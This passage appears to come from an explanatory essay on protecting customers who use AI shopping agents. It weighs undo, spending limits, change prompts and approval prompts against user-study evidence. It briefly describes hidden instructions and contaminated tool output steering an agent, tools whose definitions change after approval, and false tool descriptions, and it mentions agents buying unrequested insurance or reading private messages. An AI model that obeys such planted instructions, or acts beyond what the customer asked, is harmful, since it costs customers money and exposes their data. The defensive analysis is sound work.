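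The customer can easily remove a third lamp from her basket, so the agent doesn't need to ask before adding it. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. Relying on undo works for honest mistakes, but a dishonest shop could refuse to cancel an order, and the customer can't take back her home address once Fernhill has it.

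A spending limit works even when the customer isn't paying attention. If her bank refuses any payment above £90 on the card she uses for agents, the limit holds even if she approves the wrong prompt or Fernhill's server charges more than the quoted price. A limit doesn't stop smaller losses, though. In Yan's study, a $50 limit would have allowed both the lounge pass and an unrequested $12 insurance policy. A limit also doesn't protect personal data.

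**Prompts that report a change.** An agent that has pinned a tool's definition could prompt the user only when something important changes, with a message such as "This tool now also asks for your phone number". There appears to be no direct test of such prompts, but the browser study provides weak evidence that people pay more attention to a change. Chrome's users continued past 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that expired certificates may surprise people because the site had worked before. In Firefox, however, the type of error made little difference.

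People would get used to change prompts if Fernhill revised its descriptions every week and the agent reported each revision. A new input, such as a phone number, is a good reason to interrupt the user, and ordinary software can detect it. It is harder to tell whether a reworded description has changed in meaning, and an agent that relies on a language model to decide will sometimes get it wrong.

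### What a careful customer could notice

A customer can catch a hidden instruction or contaminated output only when it leads the agent to request approval for something that looks wrong, and people often approve such requests even when the wording is clear. In Yan's study, 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action let the agent read private messages it didn't need. If the instruction made the agent recommend a worse lamp, the customer might not be asked to approve anything.

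An ordinary prompt doesn't show whether a third party registered the tool or whether the tool has changed since. Even if browsers recorded who registered each tool and the prompt named the chat widget's maker, the company-name experiment suggests that few customers would react to a small label. The agent would have to treat the unfamiliar supplier as a reason to interrupt or refuse.

A false tool description is the hardest failure for the person approving an action to detect. In the tests by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues, the approval prompts described the next action truthfully, even if some left out important context. Their results therefore don't show how often people would catch a false description.
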